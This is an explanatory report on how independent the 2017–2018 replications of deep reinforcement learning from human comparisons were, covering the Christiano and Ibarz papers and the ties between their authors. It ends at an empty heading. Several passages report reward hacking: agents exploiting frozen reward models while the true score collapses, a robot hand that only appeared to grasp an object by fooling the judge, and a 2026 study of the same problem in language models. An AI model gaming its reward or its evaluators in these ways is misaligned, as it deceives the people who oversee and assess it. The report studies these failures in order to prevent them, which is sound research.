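# How independent were the 2017–2018 matches of deep reward learning from human comparisons?

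## The 2017 method and what would count as an independent match

Deep reward learning from human comparisons trains an artificial agent when nobody can write a formula for what the agent should do. A person watches pairs of short recordings of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one in each pair. A neural network learns from those choices to predict how much reward the person would give any behaviour, and the agent learns to collect as much of that predicted reward as it can. Six researchers published the method on 12 June 2017: Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei of OpenAI; Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg of Google's DeepMind; and Tom Brown. Developers later used versions of the method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train ChatGPT and most other chat assistants.

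Over the next eighteen months, several other papers and code releases matched all or part of that paper's result (from here on "the 2017 paper"). If strangers had found the method on their own within a few months, it would look close to inevitable, and the first group's decision to pursue it would have changed little except the date. A match by the same people, or by readers of their paper, would not suggest this.

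### Learning without a score

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts it adjusts its policy, the rule that turns states into actions, to collect as much reward as it can. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, recount that before deep learning such work often stayed with small problems, such as grid worlds or a car with a weak engine that must rock its way up a hill. Deep neural networks made harder problems feasible, and two test beds became standard. Atari is a set of about sixty video games for a 1980s console, in which the agent sees raw screen images and the game score is its reward. MuJoCo is a physics simulator in which the agent drives the joints of a simulated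 robot, such as a hopping leg or a running "cheetah".

Both come with a predefined reward, which made them convenient for testing a method that doesn't use one. The researchers could hide the reward, train the agent on human choices alone, and then use the hidden reward to measure how well the agent did.

Outside such test beds, writing the reward is often the hard part. In OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), Amodei, Christiano and their colleague Alex Ray described spending two hours on a reward function to make the hopping robot do a backflip. Their formula multiplied backward roll by a factor for height, joint movement and backward slide. The robot did flip, but much less elegantly than one trained on a human's choices.

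### How the method works

Training starts with an agent that acts at random. A program cuts clips from its behaviour, 1.5 seconds long for the robots and about 1.7 seconds for Atari, and sends them in pairs to a human. Contractors did most of the judging. They were told to choose the clip in which better things happen, or to answer "tie" or "can't tell", and a short guide defined "better" for each task. For the hopping robot, movement to the right mattered most, and height broke ties. For Atari, the contractors had to play the game for five minutes before judging clips.

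A neural network, the reward model, then learns to explain the choices. It takes in what the agent saw and did at one time step and puts out a number, $\hat r$. Adding up these numbers over a clip gives the clip's total, and the two totals fix the probability that a human prefers clip A to clip B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^A_t, a^A_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^A_t, a^A_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^B_t, a^B_t)}$$

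Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step $t$. The form is an old one. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry used it for paired comparisons in 1952, and the Elo system in chess turns a difference in ratings into a chance of winning in much the same way. Fitting the network means minimising the cross-entropy between these predictions and the human's answers, summed over all comparisons:

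$$L = -\sum \big[\, \mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A) \,\big]$$

The weight $\mu$ is 1 for the clip the human chose and 0 for the other. If the human calls a tie, each clip gets a weight of one half. "Can't tell" answers are left out of the data.

Suppose each clip has three steps. The reward model predicts 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7 for clip A, a total of 2.0, and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for clip B, a total of 1.0. Since $e^{2}$ is about 7.39 and $e^{1}$ about 2.72, the model gives A a probability of 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73. If the human picks A, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the human picks B, the loss is −ln 0.27, about 1.31, and the next training update pushes the predictions for clip A down and those for clip B up. The human's choice doesn't show which of the three steps decided it, so the network can learn that only from many comparisons in which steps appear in different combinations.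 Comparisons also don't determine the absolute level of reward. Adding 1 to every prediction changes the totals to 5 and 4 but leaves the probability at 0.73.

To allow for slips, the researchers assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, so the predicted probability can never rise above 95%. With this assumption, a single wrong click on a pair whose totals differ by 10 produces a loss of about 3 instead of about 10.

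The agent runs an ordinary deep RL algorithm and uses the reward model's output as its reward. As the agent improves, it produces new kinds of clip, which the human compares while the agent keeps training and the program refits the reward model. For the robots, a quarter of the comparisons came from the random behaviour at the start, and the rate of new comparisons then fell as training went on. To choose which pairs of clips to show the human, the program trained three reward models, drew about ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, and picked those on which the three models disagreed most.

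### What the experiments showed

The group took some care to keep the true reward from leaking. In Atari, they blacked out the part of the screen that shows the score. They also removed the signals that end an episode when a robot falls or a player dies, because an agent can learn a lot about a task from when an episode ends.

On eight MuJoCo tasks, 700 comparisons brought the agents close to the performance of ordinary RL with the true reward, though training was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, which a program generates from the true reward, the agents did slightly better than with the true reward. The group attributed this to the learned reward rewarding behaviour that usually leads to success, which guided the agent earlier. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. On the four-legged "ant" they were clearly better, apparently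 because the contractors were told to favour a robot that stood upright.

Atari was harder. The researchers used 5,500 human comparisons on each of seven games, and the agents learned a good deal on most of them but did not match ordinary RL on all of them. Agents trained on synthetic comparisons matched or nearly matched those trained on the true score on BeamRider and Pong, approached them slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and never caught up on Space Invaders and Breakout. Agents did about as well with human comparisons as with the same number of synthetic ones, or slightly worse, and often only as well as with 40% fewer synthetic comparisons. On Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback could not get past the first level. On the racing game Enduro, it beat the same RL algorithm trained on the true score, because an agent exploring at random seldom overtakes a car and the humans rewarded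 any progress towards overtaking.

The group also taught behaviours for which no score existed. The hopping robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from about 900 comparisons. These took a human less than an hour, while the agent went through some 70 hours of simulated experience. The cheetah learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro driver learned to stay level with the other cars from about 1,300. The evidence for these behaviours is a set of videos, which the researchers judged themselves.

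The human evidence is weaker than the charts suggest. The synthetic curves average five runs on the robots and three on Atari, but each human curve is a single run. An author also gave the feedback on two of the eight robots. Human judgments can be wrong too, as with a robot hand in OpenAI's announcement that learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

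### What the first group took from others

Little of the loop was new. The 2017 group described their basic approach as that of two earlier papers from a team at Université Paris-Sud. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) had an agent demonstrate a behaviour, an expert rank it against the best so far, and an algorithm refit a utility function and look for a better policy. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) added a model of the user's mistakes. The 2017 group credited their way of querying the human to a paper from Oregon State University, *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012), which asked for judgements on pairs of short snippets of behaviour and picked snippets on which plausible policies disagreed. All three papers tackled small problems. *APRIL* dealt with the car on the hill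 and a simulated cancer treatment, with a program standing in for the expert, and needed about fifteen rankings to catch up with a rival method that started from an expert demonstration. *Programming by Feedback* went as far as balancing a simulated bicycle and getting a small humanoid robot to raise its hand. The Oregon State paper used four classic control problems and an automated expert.

Christiano and his co-authors claimed scale as their contribution, presenting their work as the first evidence that such techniques could work economically with state-of-the-art deep RL. The Paris-Sud team had used a utility function linear in a summary of each whole trajectory, and a few dozen rankings at most. The 2017 group used deep networks, short clips and thousands of comparisons. They estimated that 5,000 Atari comparisons took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum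 wage, compared with about $25 for computing. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, who were outside the group, supported the claim in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2017), judging that the deep network "greatly improves on the scalability" of learning but needs many preferences. Riad Akrour, the survey's second author, had strong reason to dispute the novelty because he was first author of both Paris-Sud papers.

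### Four parts of the result

The 2017 result has four parts: comparisons as the training signal, a deep network as the reward model, collecting comparisons while the agent learns, and success on hard benchmarks. A later paper may match only some of these, and some matches would prove much more than others.

Comparisons had plenty of precedent. The table of algorithms in Wirth and colleagues' survey has fourteen entries besides the 2017 paper, all based on some kind of preference. A group that turned to comparisons in late 2017 could draw on this literature and needed no help from OpenAI or DeepMind. The choice still affected performance. When the 2017 group trained reward models on numerical scores for clips instead, the robots did much worse because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari, neither comparisons nor scores were consistently better.

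Researchers had also tried reward models more flexible than a linear formula. The survey mentions decision trees, Gaussian processes and kernel methods, and one team had used a neural network to rank actions as early as 2012. The new step in 2017 was using a deep network that could predict rewards from raw images. The MuJoCo robot tasks are a weak test of that step because, by the 2017 group's own account, the true rewards are second-degree polynomials of the inputs and a much simpler model would have been enough. Matching the robot results alone would therefore leave the deep reward model largely unmatched.

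Earlier work, including *APRIL* and work by Wilson and colleagues, had also collected comparisons during training. When the 2017 group instead gathered all the comparisons at the beginning, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had not been trained on the agent's later behaviour and had captured only part of the goal. A match that fits its reward model only once, on a fixed set of clips, therefore omits a step the method seems to need.

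The remaining part, the benchmarks, is the only one with no precedent. It is also the easiest to check, since Atari and MuJoCo are public and come with scores. Zhang and colleagues' table of recent work credits the 2017 paper with eight MuJoCo tasks and seven Atari games. Two other preference-learning papers in the table, both from 2018, cover robots handing over objects and simulated robot manipulation. Those problems may be harder or easier, but their results can't be compared directly with the 2017 ones.

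Choosing questions by disagreement does not count as a separate part of the method, because it came from earlier work and did worse than picking clips at random in some of the 2017 group's tasks.

### The tests

This report counts a match as an independent discovery if the researchers reached the idea without help from the first group's members, code, private communication or published paper. It judges each case by five questions.

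The simplest test of independence is whether a later work shares an author with the 2017 paper. A single shared author rules out independent discovery, even if the later work is new in other ways. The 2017 author list slightly undercounts the people connected to the work, since Alex Ray signed OpenAI's announcement but is not an author of the paper.

Shared code leaves traces in imports, copied files and acknowledgements, and sometimes in arbitrary constants. For example, the 2017 group trained their Atari reward model on only the most recent 3,000 comparisons. If a second program uses the same number, that number almost certainly came from the 2017 work, through either the code or the paper's appendix.

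Private contact is harder to detect. The 2017 paper thanks nine people for reading drafts, so at least nine people besides the authors knew the method before it was public. Two of them, Olivier Pietquin and Bilal Piot, had co-written a 2016 paper on inferring a reward from scored behaviour. That work is close enough that a similar paper from either of them in late 2017 would have needed careful checking before it counted as independent. Colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind could also have heard about the project in conversation. An acknowledgement or a common employer makes contact likely, but the absence of both doesn't rule it out.

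Other researchers could first read the published paper on 12 June 2017, when it appeared and Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) announced it on DeepMind's site in *Learning through human feedback*. OpenAI's post followed a day later. A later paper's citation shows that its writers knew of the 2017 paper by the time they finished writing, but not whether they knew of it when they had the idea, because scholars routinely add references to recent work just before they submit.

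The last question is therefore whether the work was under way before 12 June 2017. Submission dates, workshop versions and a code repository's history can all answer this, provided they cover the matching part of the work and not just the project as a whole. Wirth and colleagues submitted their survey in December 2016, revised it in November 2017 and published it that December. The project began before the 2017 paper appeared, but the survey's passages on deep reward models discuss that paper, so they must come from the revision. If a research paper had the same history, a reader who checked only the submission date would mistake an idea learned from the 2017 paper for an independent discovery.

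These tests mostly assess whether the idea was independent, but a match can also be independent in its implementation or its evidence. The implementation is independent if the researchers wrote their own program from a description. The evidence is independent if they ran their own experiments, with their own judges if the claim concerns human judgement. If a student reads the 2017 paper, writes the code from scratch and recruits friends to compare clips, the implementation and evidence are largely independent, but the idea is not. Someone who reruns the first group's code gets new evidence, but it is limited because any bug in the program will still be there.

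Only independence of the idea is evidence of how soon others would have found the method unaided. The other two kinds bear on whether the method works, which was a reasonable question in 2017 because the results rested on one human run per task. For the same reason, the source of the comparisons matters in a reproduction. Synthetic comparisons can confirm that the reward model and the RL algorithm work together as described, but testing whether people can supply comparisons good enough to train on requires human comparisons.

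## The 2018 Atari paper that combined demonstrations with comparisons

The closest match to the 2017 result came seventeen months later. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine Atari games without showing them the score, using clip comparisons and a deep reward model much like those of 2017. They added demonstrations, recordings of an expert playing each game. Three of the six authors had also co-written the 2017 paper, so the work isn't an independent discovery, but it is evidence about whether the method works. The researchers changed the learning algorithm, ran most experiments three times, added three games on which comparisons alone were unlikely to succeed, and closely examined how learned rewards go wrong.

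### Two weaknesses of comparisons on their own

Comparisons can only teach an agent about behaviour it already shows. An agent that starts by acting at random sees little of a difficult game, so its clips look alike and the person comparing them has little basis for preferring one. Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game in which points are rare, is an extreme case. In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) trained an agent on the game's true score. It averaged 0.1 points, while their human player never scored below 32,300.

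Comparisons also carry little information. Ibarz and colleagues estimated that an hour of human work yields only a few hundred bits. A choice between two clips is worth at most one bit, and they put the rate at 750 choices an hour, some of them ties or mistakes. Someone playing an Atari game picks one of 18 actions fifteen times a second, or 54,000 times an hour. Many of those choices repeat the one before, but an hour of play still carries far more information than an hour of comparisons.

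Demonstrations need someone who can play well, whereas comparisons only need someone who can judge which of two clips went better. An agent that only imitates also can't get much better than its teacher. The plan was to use demonstrations to get the agent to the interesting parts of a game, and comparisons to improve its play from there.

### How DQfD learns from demonstrations

To learn from the demonstrations, the group used deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD), which Hester and colleagues had developed at DeepMind and posted in April 2017. DQfD builds on the deep Q-network, a standard agent for Atari. For each action $a$ in state $s$, the network estimates a value $Q(s,a)$, which is the reward the agent can expect from then on if it takes that action and plays well afterwards, with later rewards counting slightly less. The agent nearly always takes the action with the highest value.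 Training moves each estimate towards the reward the agent just received plus the highest value in the next state. The agent keeps its past steps in a large replay buffer and trains on samples from it.

An expert's recording doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because it contains only the actions the expert took. Nothing in it shows what the other actions would have been worth, so the network's values for them are arbitrary. The update rule then picks the highest of these arbitrary values and spreads it back to earlier states. Hester and colleagues dealt with this by adding a penalty on the demonstrated steps, which earlier work on imitation had introduced:

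$$J_E = \max_a \big[\, Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a) \,\big] - Q(s,a_E)$$

Here $a_E$ is the expert's action. The margin $l$ is zero for that action and a fixed positive number, 1 in the 2018 paper, for every other action. Suppose the network values the expert's action at 2.0 and two alternatives at 1.8 and 0.5. Adding the margin raises the alternatives to 2.8 and 1.5, so the maximum is 2.8 and the penalty is 0.8. Training raises the value of the expert's action and lowers that of the close alternative until the expert's action is ahead by at least 1 and the penalty is zero. An agent that takes the highest-valued action will then copy the expert. It also has ordinary value estimates, which it can keep improving through trial and error.

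DQfD trains on the demonstrations alone before the agent starts playing. The agent then adds its own experience to the same replay buffer. New experience eventually replaces old experience but never the demonstrations, which the program samples more often than their share of the buffer. Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on 42 Atari games, with the true score as reward. Over the first million steps, it did better than a similar agent without demonstrations on 41 of them. It learned to beat the human's best recorded game on 14. An agent that only imitated the same recordings did worse than the human on every game.

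All of this still required the game score, which Ibarz and colleagues replaced with the reward model. Their replay buffer contains no rewards, because the current reward model computes them each time the agent draws a sample. So a correction to the reward model also changes what the agent learns from its old experience and from the demonstrations.

### The training protocol

Each run started with recordings of three to nine games played by an expert game tester, which Hester and colleagues had already used. The agent first trained on these recordings alone, for 20,000 batches. The reward model was still untrained and output small random numbers, so the agent learned essentially from the imitation penalty at this stage.

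The agent then played, and a program cut clips from its play at random and paired them. An annotator, either a human contractor or a program that could read the true score, compared the first 500 pairs. Since the agent could already imitate the expert a little, these clips were likely to show more of the game than random play would. The reward model trained on these comparisons for 50,000 batches, using the same formula as in 2017.

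The agent then pretrained on the recorded demonstrations a second time, for a longer run of 60,000 batches. DQfD's value updates require a reward for every demonstrated step, and the reward model could now supply meaningful ones.

The main loop had 500 rounds. In each round the agent played 100,000 steps while the reward model stayed fixed. The program drew new pairs of clips from that play, the annotator compared them, and the reward model trained for another 6,250 batches on all the comparisons so far. The 2017 group had chosen pairs by the disagreement among several reward models. Ibarz and colleagues dropped this method because it did no better than random choice and slowed training. The number of pairs requested fell from roughly 50 a round at the start to about five at the end. Human annotators compared their pairs about every six hours, or once every twelve rounds, so a run with human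 comparisons took around ten days.

In some runs the researchers also generated comparisons automatically from the recordings. The program paired each clip in the first 500 pairs with a random clip from the demonstrations and recorded the demonstration as better. Five hundred pairs contain 1,000 clips, so this added 1,000 labels and tripled the data for the reward model's first round of training. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, summarise the assumption as human play always being preferable to the agent's. The 2018 group relied on it only for the agent's earliest play, when it was usually reasonable, though least so in games where the expert was mediocre.

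### Nine games and four budgets of comparisons

Six of the nine games came from the 2017 paper. The researchers left out Space Invaders because they had no recordings of it, and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because they are hard to explore. Each run lasted 50 million agent steps, or about 39 days of play at normal speed. As in 2017, the researchers blacked out the score and hid the signals that a life or a game had ended.

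The full schedule allowed 6,800 comparisons, about nine hours of human work. Reduced schedules allowed 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. Each comparison covers two clips of 25 steps, so the full schedule covers 340,000 steps, or 0.68% of the agent's 50 million, and the smallest covers 0.11%. The agent depended on the reward model's predictions for the rest of its experience.

Most of the comparisons were synthetic, which let the group run each setup three times. Contractors with no RL experience supplied human comparisons on the full and half schedules, but only for the setup that used demonstrations and comparisons without automatic labels. For reference, the group also trained some agents by imitation alone and others on comparisons without demonstrations.

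### What each signal contributed

"Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari" gives different counts of how often the combination beat pure imitation. The count is seven of the nine games in the abstract and eight in the results section, where Private Eye is the only exception. The results section also reports that the combination won in every condition in six games. In the discussion, the figure of seven applies to small amounts of feedback, about 1,000 comparisons. Seven is therefore probably the count for the shortest schedule, and eight the count when the agent had more comparisons.

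The table compares average scores. The last column shows agents trained with demonstrations, the full schedule of synthetic comparisons and automatic labels. The imitation and true-score columns come from Hester and colleagues, who used slightly different settings.

| Game | Expert | Imitation only | DQfD with true score | DQfD with reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 366 | 5,170 | 4,100 |
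| Breakout | 38 | 3.5 | 310 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 135 | 1,930 | 1,200 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 5,903 | 106,000 | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 576 | 4,640 | 3,000 |
| Pong | −8 | −20 | 11 | 19 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 43,048 | 42,500 | 52,000 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 5,134 | 21,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 196 | 12,400 | 500 |

Private Eye is the exception because imitation works unusually well there. Even DQfD with the true score did no better than imitation. Adding comparisons to the demonstrations made performance much worse on this game unless the group also used automatic labels, in which case the agent reached 52,000.

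"Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari" claims superhuman play on Pong and Enduro, but the comparison is with a single game tester, who won none of three recorded games of Pong and averaged 641 on Enduro. The agents averaged 19 on Pong, where the maximum is 21, and 1,200 on Enduro. Neither result depended on demonstrations. Agents trained on comparisons alone also scored 19 on Pong, and they scored higher on Enduro, at 1,600, because imitating a poor driver held the other agents back. On Breakout, the agents' score of 85 is above the tester's best, 79, but the paper doesn't count it as superhuman, perhaps because scores on that game varied so much between runs.

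Demonstrations mattered on the games that are hard to explore. Without them, agents made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, and extra comparisons didn't help on Hero. On Qbert, an agent with demonstrations and the shortest schedule did better than one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically one playthrough, was enough for a significant improvement, and half worked about as well as all of them. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

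The agents still performed far below the expert on several games. The worst case was Seaquest, in which the player steers a submarine. The agents never learned to surface, partly because the researchers had hidden the ends of games and replaced them with a small penalty. An agent that stayed underwater gained more from the extra time for shooting than it lost from the penalty.

Automatic labels raised scores on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye but lowered them on Breakout, where the expert never used the best tactic, tunneling through the bricks so that the ball bounces around behind them. In reports published by NeurIPS (2018), two of the paper's three referees worried about this kind of case and asked why the agent should keep demonstrations forever if the expert might play badly. The group had tried something close to dropping them by gradually phasing out the imitation penalty,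 which raised scores on Enduro and lowered them on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The right setting therefore depends on how good the expert is.

Agents that relied on demonstrations were also fragile. In some runs, the researchers accidentally blacked out the score in slightly different places in the recordings and in the agent's own view. In the games where agents relied most on demonstrations, this mismatch reduced the agent's score to zero.

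### Why human comparisons did worse than synthetic ones

Human comparisons beat synthetic ones only on BeamRider. The two performed about equally well on most games, but human comparisons did clearly worse on Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. As in 2017, the human results come from single runs. Unlike in 2017, the group examined the learned rewards to find out what had gone wrong.

An agent could score badly because the reward model didn't fit the comparisons, the agent didn't maximise the learned reward, the annotators made mistakes, or the annotators were rewarding something other than points. To tell these causes apart, the researchers plotted the learned reward against the true score over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. A perfect reward model would put every point on a straight line. Reward models trained on synthetic comparisons came reasonably close in most games, so the fitting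 worked. With human comparisons, the learned reward failed to track the true score in exactly the three games where the agents had done badly.

Much of the trouble came from annotators trying to help. In Pong and Breakout they gave priority to hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent sometimes did best by dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the player died, which the game's own score does not punish, and the agent became passive. Annotators also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction. This created what the paper calls "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive, useless behaviour instead of encouraging exploration. In the 2017 experiments, similar encouragement had helped the Enduro agent to overtake cars, so the effect of this kind of help is hard to predict.

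Between 5% and 10% of the comparisons were also plain mistakes. The group tested the effect of such mistakes by mixing wrong answers into the synthetic data. Performance barely fell in most games but dropped significantly in Montezuma's Revenge, probably because so few clips from that game contain any points. Most pairs are therefore ties, and a wrong answer can spoil one of the few comparisons that carry information.

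One referee found it unclear whether the contractors were inexperienced or people are simply bad at giving this sort of feedback. The same referee suspected that the synthetic comparisons were just another way of giving the agent the game's score. That suspicion is partly fair. The agents saw the score only through a few thousand comparisons, but no program could answer such comparisons for a real task without a score. The relevant evidence for such a task is the human runs, which included only one run per game and schedule and clearly failed on three of the nine games.

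Another referee asked whether a person could tell a clip worth 23 points from one worth 24. The reward models often couldn't tell such clips apart either. In Enduro, points accumulate continuously with speed, so near-identical clips can differ by a point, and the program still labels one as better. The reward model's loss on that game was more than four times the lowest possible value. The agent still drove well because the model had learned the large events, such as crashes. Preferences are worse at conveying how much larger one reward is than another. A clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 and to one worth 100, and both comparisons look the same in the data. The model can learn the difference only if other pairs happen to include the values in between.

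### What happened when the reward model stopped learning

In 2017, some Pong agents ended up in endless rallies when their reward model was trained only on an agent's early play. Ibarz and colleagues tried a similar setup with much better data. For each game, they took the reward model from the most successful run after it had learned from the full schedule of comparisons. They then froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

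The new agents did not do significantly better than normally trained agents on any game, even though a finished reward model should make the task easier. On Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse. In these three games the predicted reward rose sharply while the true score collapsed. The agents had found behaviour that earned too much reward from the model, and no annotator was there to rate it lower.

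In normal training such loopholes tend to close, because the exploit appears in new clips, an annotator prefers the alternatives, and the next update corrects the reward model. The group still saw temporary drops in the score, especially when the comparisons contained many errors, but found no lasting exploitation. The frozen-model result is stronger evidence than the 2017 one for collecting comparisons while the agent learns, because the frozen models had already learned from the whole course of a successful run and a new agent could still find behaviour that they scored wrongly.

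Language models trained on comparisons have the same problem. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing on a reward model alone. The reward model's scores kept rising, but performance on outside benchmarks eventually declined. Their remedy also works during training, when a language model periodically reads samples of the output and writes penalties for recurring flaws that the reward model appears to reward. This let them train for longer and improved the results.

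### What was new, and how the combination stands now

Two of the three referees accurately described the paper as a combination of existing methods. The group took DQfD from one DeepMind paper and the comparison loop from another paper that half of them had helped to write. Their contribution was to replace the score in DQfD with a learned reward, so that demonstrations and comparisons could be used together on tasks with no score.

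They also showed that the method worked with more than one RL algorithm. The 2017 Atari agents had used a policy-gradient algorithm, which adjusts the policy directly, while the 2018 agents learned the value of each action and chose accordingly. Finally, they took the analysis of reward models much further than the 2017 group, which had reported odd behaviour such as the Pong rallies. They plotted learned rewards against true ones, measured the effect of wrong answers and trained new agents on finished reward models, none of which the earlier group had done.

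According to *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025), training on demonstrations first and on comparisons afterwards has since become the standard approach. The paper cites the 2018 work as an example, alongside later work from Stanford. Developers of chat assistants often follow the same order. Brown and colleagues think training in two stages wastes information and propose using both signals throughout. Their algorithm ranks every good demonstration above everything the agent does, which extends the 2018 paper's automatic labels to the whole of training. On four control tasks with synthetic feedback, it clearly beat a baseline that learned a reward from demonstrations and then refined it with comparisons. This doesn't show that it would beat the 2018 method, in which the agent keeps training on the demonstrations to the end.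 Demonstrations alone did best on two of the tasks, demonstrations plus comparisons on the third, and a mixture that also included bad demonstrations on the fourth.

Automatic labels are now used on a far larger scale. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a general reward model for robots on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. Their program pairs an expert demonstration with a failed attempt at the same task and marks the demonstration as better, so failures can be used for training without extra human labelling. It also creates failures by playing part of a successful recording backwards. In the group's policy-learning experiments, robots trained using the reward model succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as with the best alternatives.

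## Who wrote the 2018 paper and what it took from the 2017 one

The 2018 Atari paper took its idea from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), but its program and evidence could still be partly independent. The more the 2018 team did from scratch, the more its success adds to the earlier one, because a team that reuses another's choices may also repeat its mistakes.

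### Authors, readers and newcomers

Jan Leike and Shane Legg of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of OpenAI co-wrote both papers. Miljan Martic of DeepMind co-wrote only the first, but Ibarz and colleagues thank him for feedback and discussions on the second. Paul Christiano, the first author in 2017, appears in the 2018 paper only in its citations. The December 2017 NIPS conference version of the 2017 paper lists Tom Brown at Google Brain, with a note that he did the work while at OpenAI.

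The newcomers were Borja Ibarz and Tobias Pohlen of DeepMind and Geoffrey Irving of OpenAI. The 2017 paper had three authors from each lab. The 2018 paper had four from DeepMind, including the first author, and two from OpenAI.

Bilal Piot and Olivier Pietquin also link the two papers. They read drafts of the 2017 paper, and the 2018 group thanks them again. They had also co-written DQfD, the method of learning from demonstrations that the 2018 agents used, which appeared two months before the 2017 paper. So at least two people knew both of the methods combined in 2018 before the 2017 paper was public. The 2017 group knew DQfD too and cited it as an example of a wider trend towards deep learning in this area. The 2018 group still had to decide to combine the two methods and make the combination work, but it didn't have to search for either of them.

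Ibarz and colleagues call the 2017 paper "the direct predecessor of our work" and say the two share the same tasks, rewards, agent network design and method of learning from comparisons.

### How the two labs came to work together

The collaboration grew out of a small group. In *#3* (Wiblin, 2017), a podcast episode recorded about three weeks after the 2017 paper came out, Amodei described OpenAI's safety team as himself and Christiano, with a third person due to start within weeks. OpenAI had about 55 employees at the time. Amodei and Christiano had already co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which lists ways AI systems can go wrong that researchers could study on existing systems. Amodei presented the work on comparisons as a step on two of those problems. One is that an agent may find an unintended way to earn its reward, and the other is that people don't have time to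 check everything an agent does.

Amodei also told Wiblin that the joint work came partly from a wish to have the two organisations work together. He had known some of DeepMind's founders for a while, and he thought that friendships and active collaboration between labs made conflict less likely. He mentioned Irving too, as a friend who was using neural networks to prove theorems. Irving, one of the 2018 newcomers, was therefore already in touch with a 2017 author by the summer of 2017.

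From the start, both labs described the partnership as ongoing. In DeepMind's announcement, Leike and colleagues called the 2017 paper the first results of the collaboration and named the three people from each lab. OpenAI wrote a day later that the two organisations planned to keep collaborating on long-term AI safety. The 2017 group also thanked both labs for "supporting and encouraging this collaboration".

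The best evidence that the follow-up was joint comes from Leike. In *#23* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an episode of the same podcast, he said that DeepMind had just started collaborating with OpenAI on technical safety and that the two were "currently doing more follow up work". The episode came out in March 2018, but it was probably recorded in the autumn of 2017, because the interviewer says he spoke to Amodei "a couple of months ago". Leike didn't name the follow-up project, and there may have been several. If he meant the Atari work, the two labs were working on it within a few months of the first paper, about a year before the second one appeared.

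Because the partnership existed to share safety research, a similar method from anyone in either lab's safety team in late 2017 or 2018 could hardly count as independent, even without a shared author. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that DeepMind also collaborated with the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where he had been a researcher for about six months before joining DeepMind. Owain Evans, another reader of the 2017 drafts, had written a paper with Leike in 2016 on agents that are penalized for observing their rewards. Evans then co-wrote a 2018 paper in which a human blocks an agent's unsafe actions. That method is too different to match the 2017 result, but these ties show how few people studied these questions and how often they worked together.

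### A next step announced in advance

The first group also planned to work on the topic of the 2018 paper. In June 2017, Leike and colleagues wrote that people had to review several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, and that this number would have to fall for the method to be useful in the real world. OpenAI promised to keep working on reducing it and suggested that learning from comparisons could complement imitation learning. The 2018 paper combines the two and, by its own estimate, roughly halves the human time.

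Amodei was more specific in an interview for The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017). He proposed two ways to reduce the supervision needed. One was semi-supervised learning, in which a model also learns from unlabelled examples. The other was feedback that carries more information, such as language or pointing at parts of the screen.

Both proposals appear in the 2018 paper. The 2018 group tried a leading semi-supervised technique on the reward model, since every screen the agent sees is an unlabelled example. It brought little improvement and made training less stable, so the group reported it in an appendix of unsuccessful ideas. The second proposal became one of the paper's two main motivations, though the richer feedback the group chose was demonstrations, which Amodei had not mentioned to The Register.

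In the 2017 preprint, however, Christiano and his co-authors argued that attempts to reduce the number of comparisons were already bringing diminishing returns, because computing cost about as much as the human work. The conference version omits this argument. The 2017 group therefore had some doubts about the direction the 2018 paper took, and the later team did more than carry out a fixed plan.

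The research on failures also continued. Leike told Wiblin and Harris in an interview that he wanted to know all the ways such a system could fail. He gave the example of a reward model that stops getting feedback while the agent keeps changing. The 2018 experiments with frozen reward models then tested this failure on more games. Leike also wondered how much feedback an agent needs and whether people could give less of it over time. The 2018 experiments used four different numbers of comparisons, which is a direct way to find out.

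### Who did what

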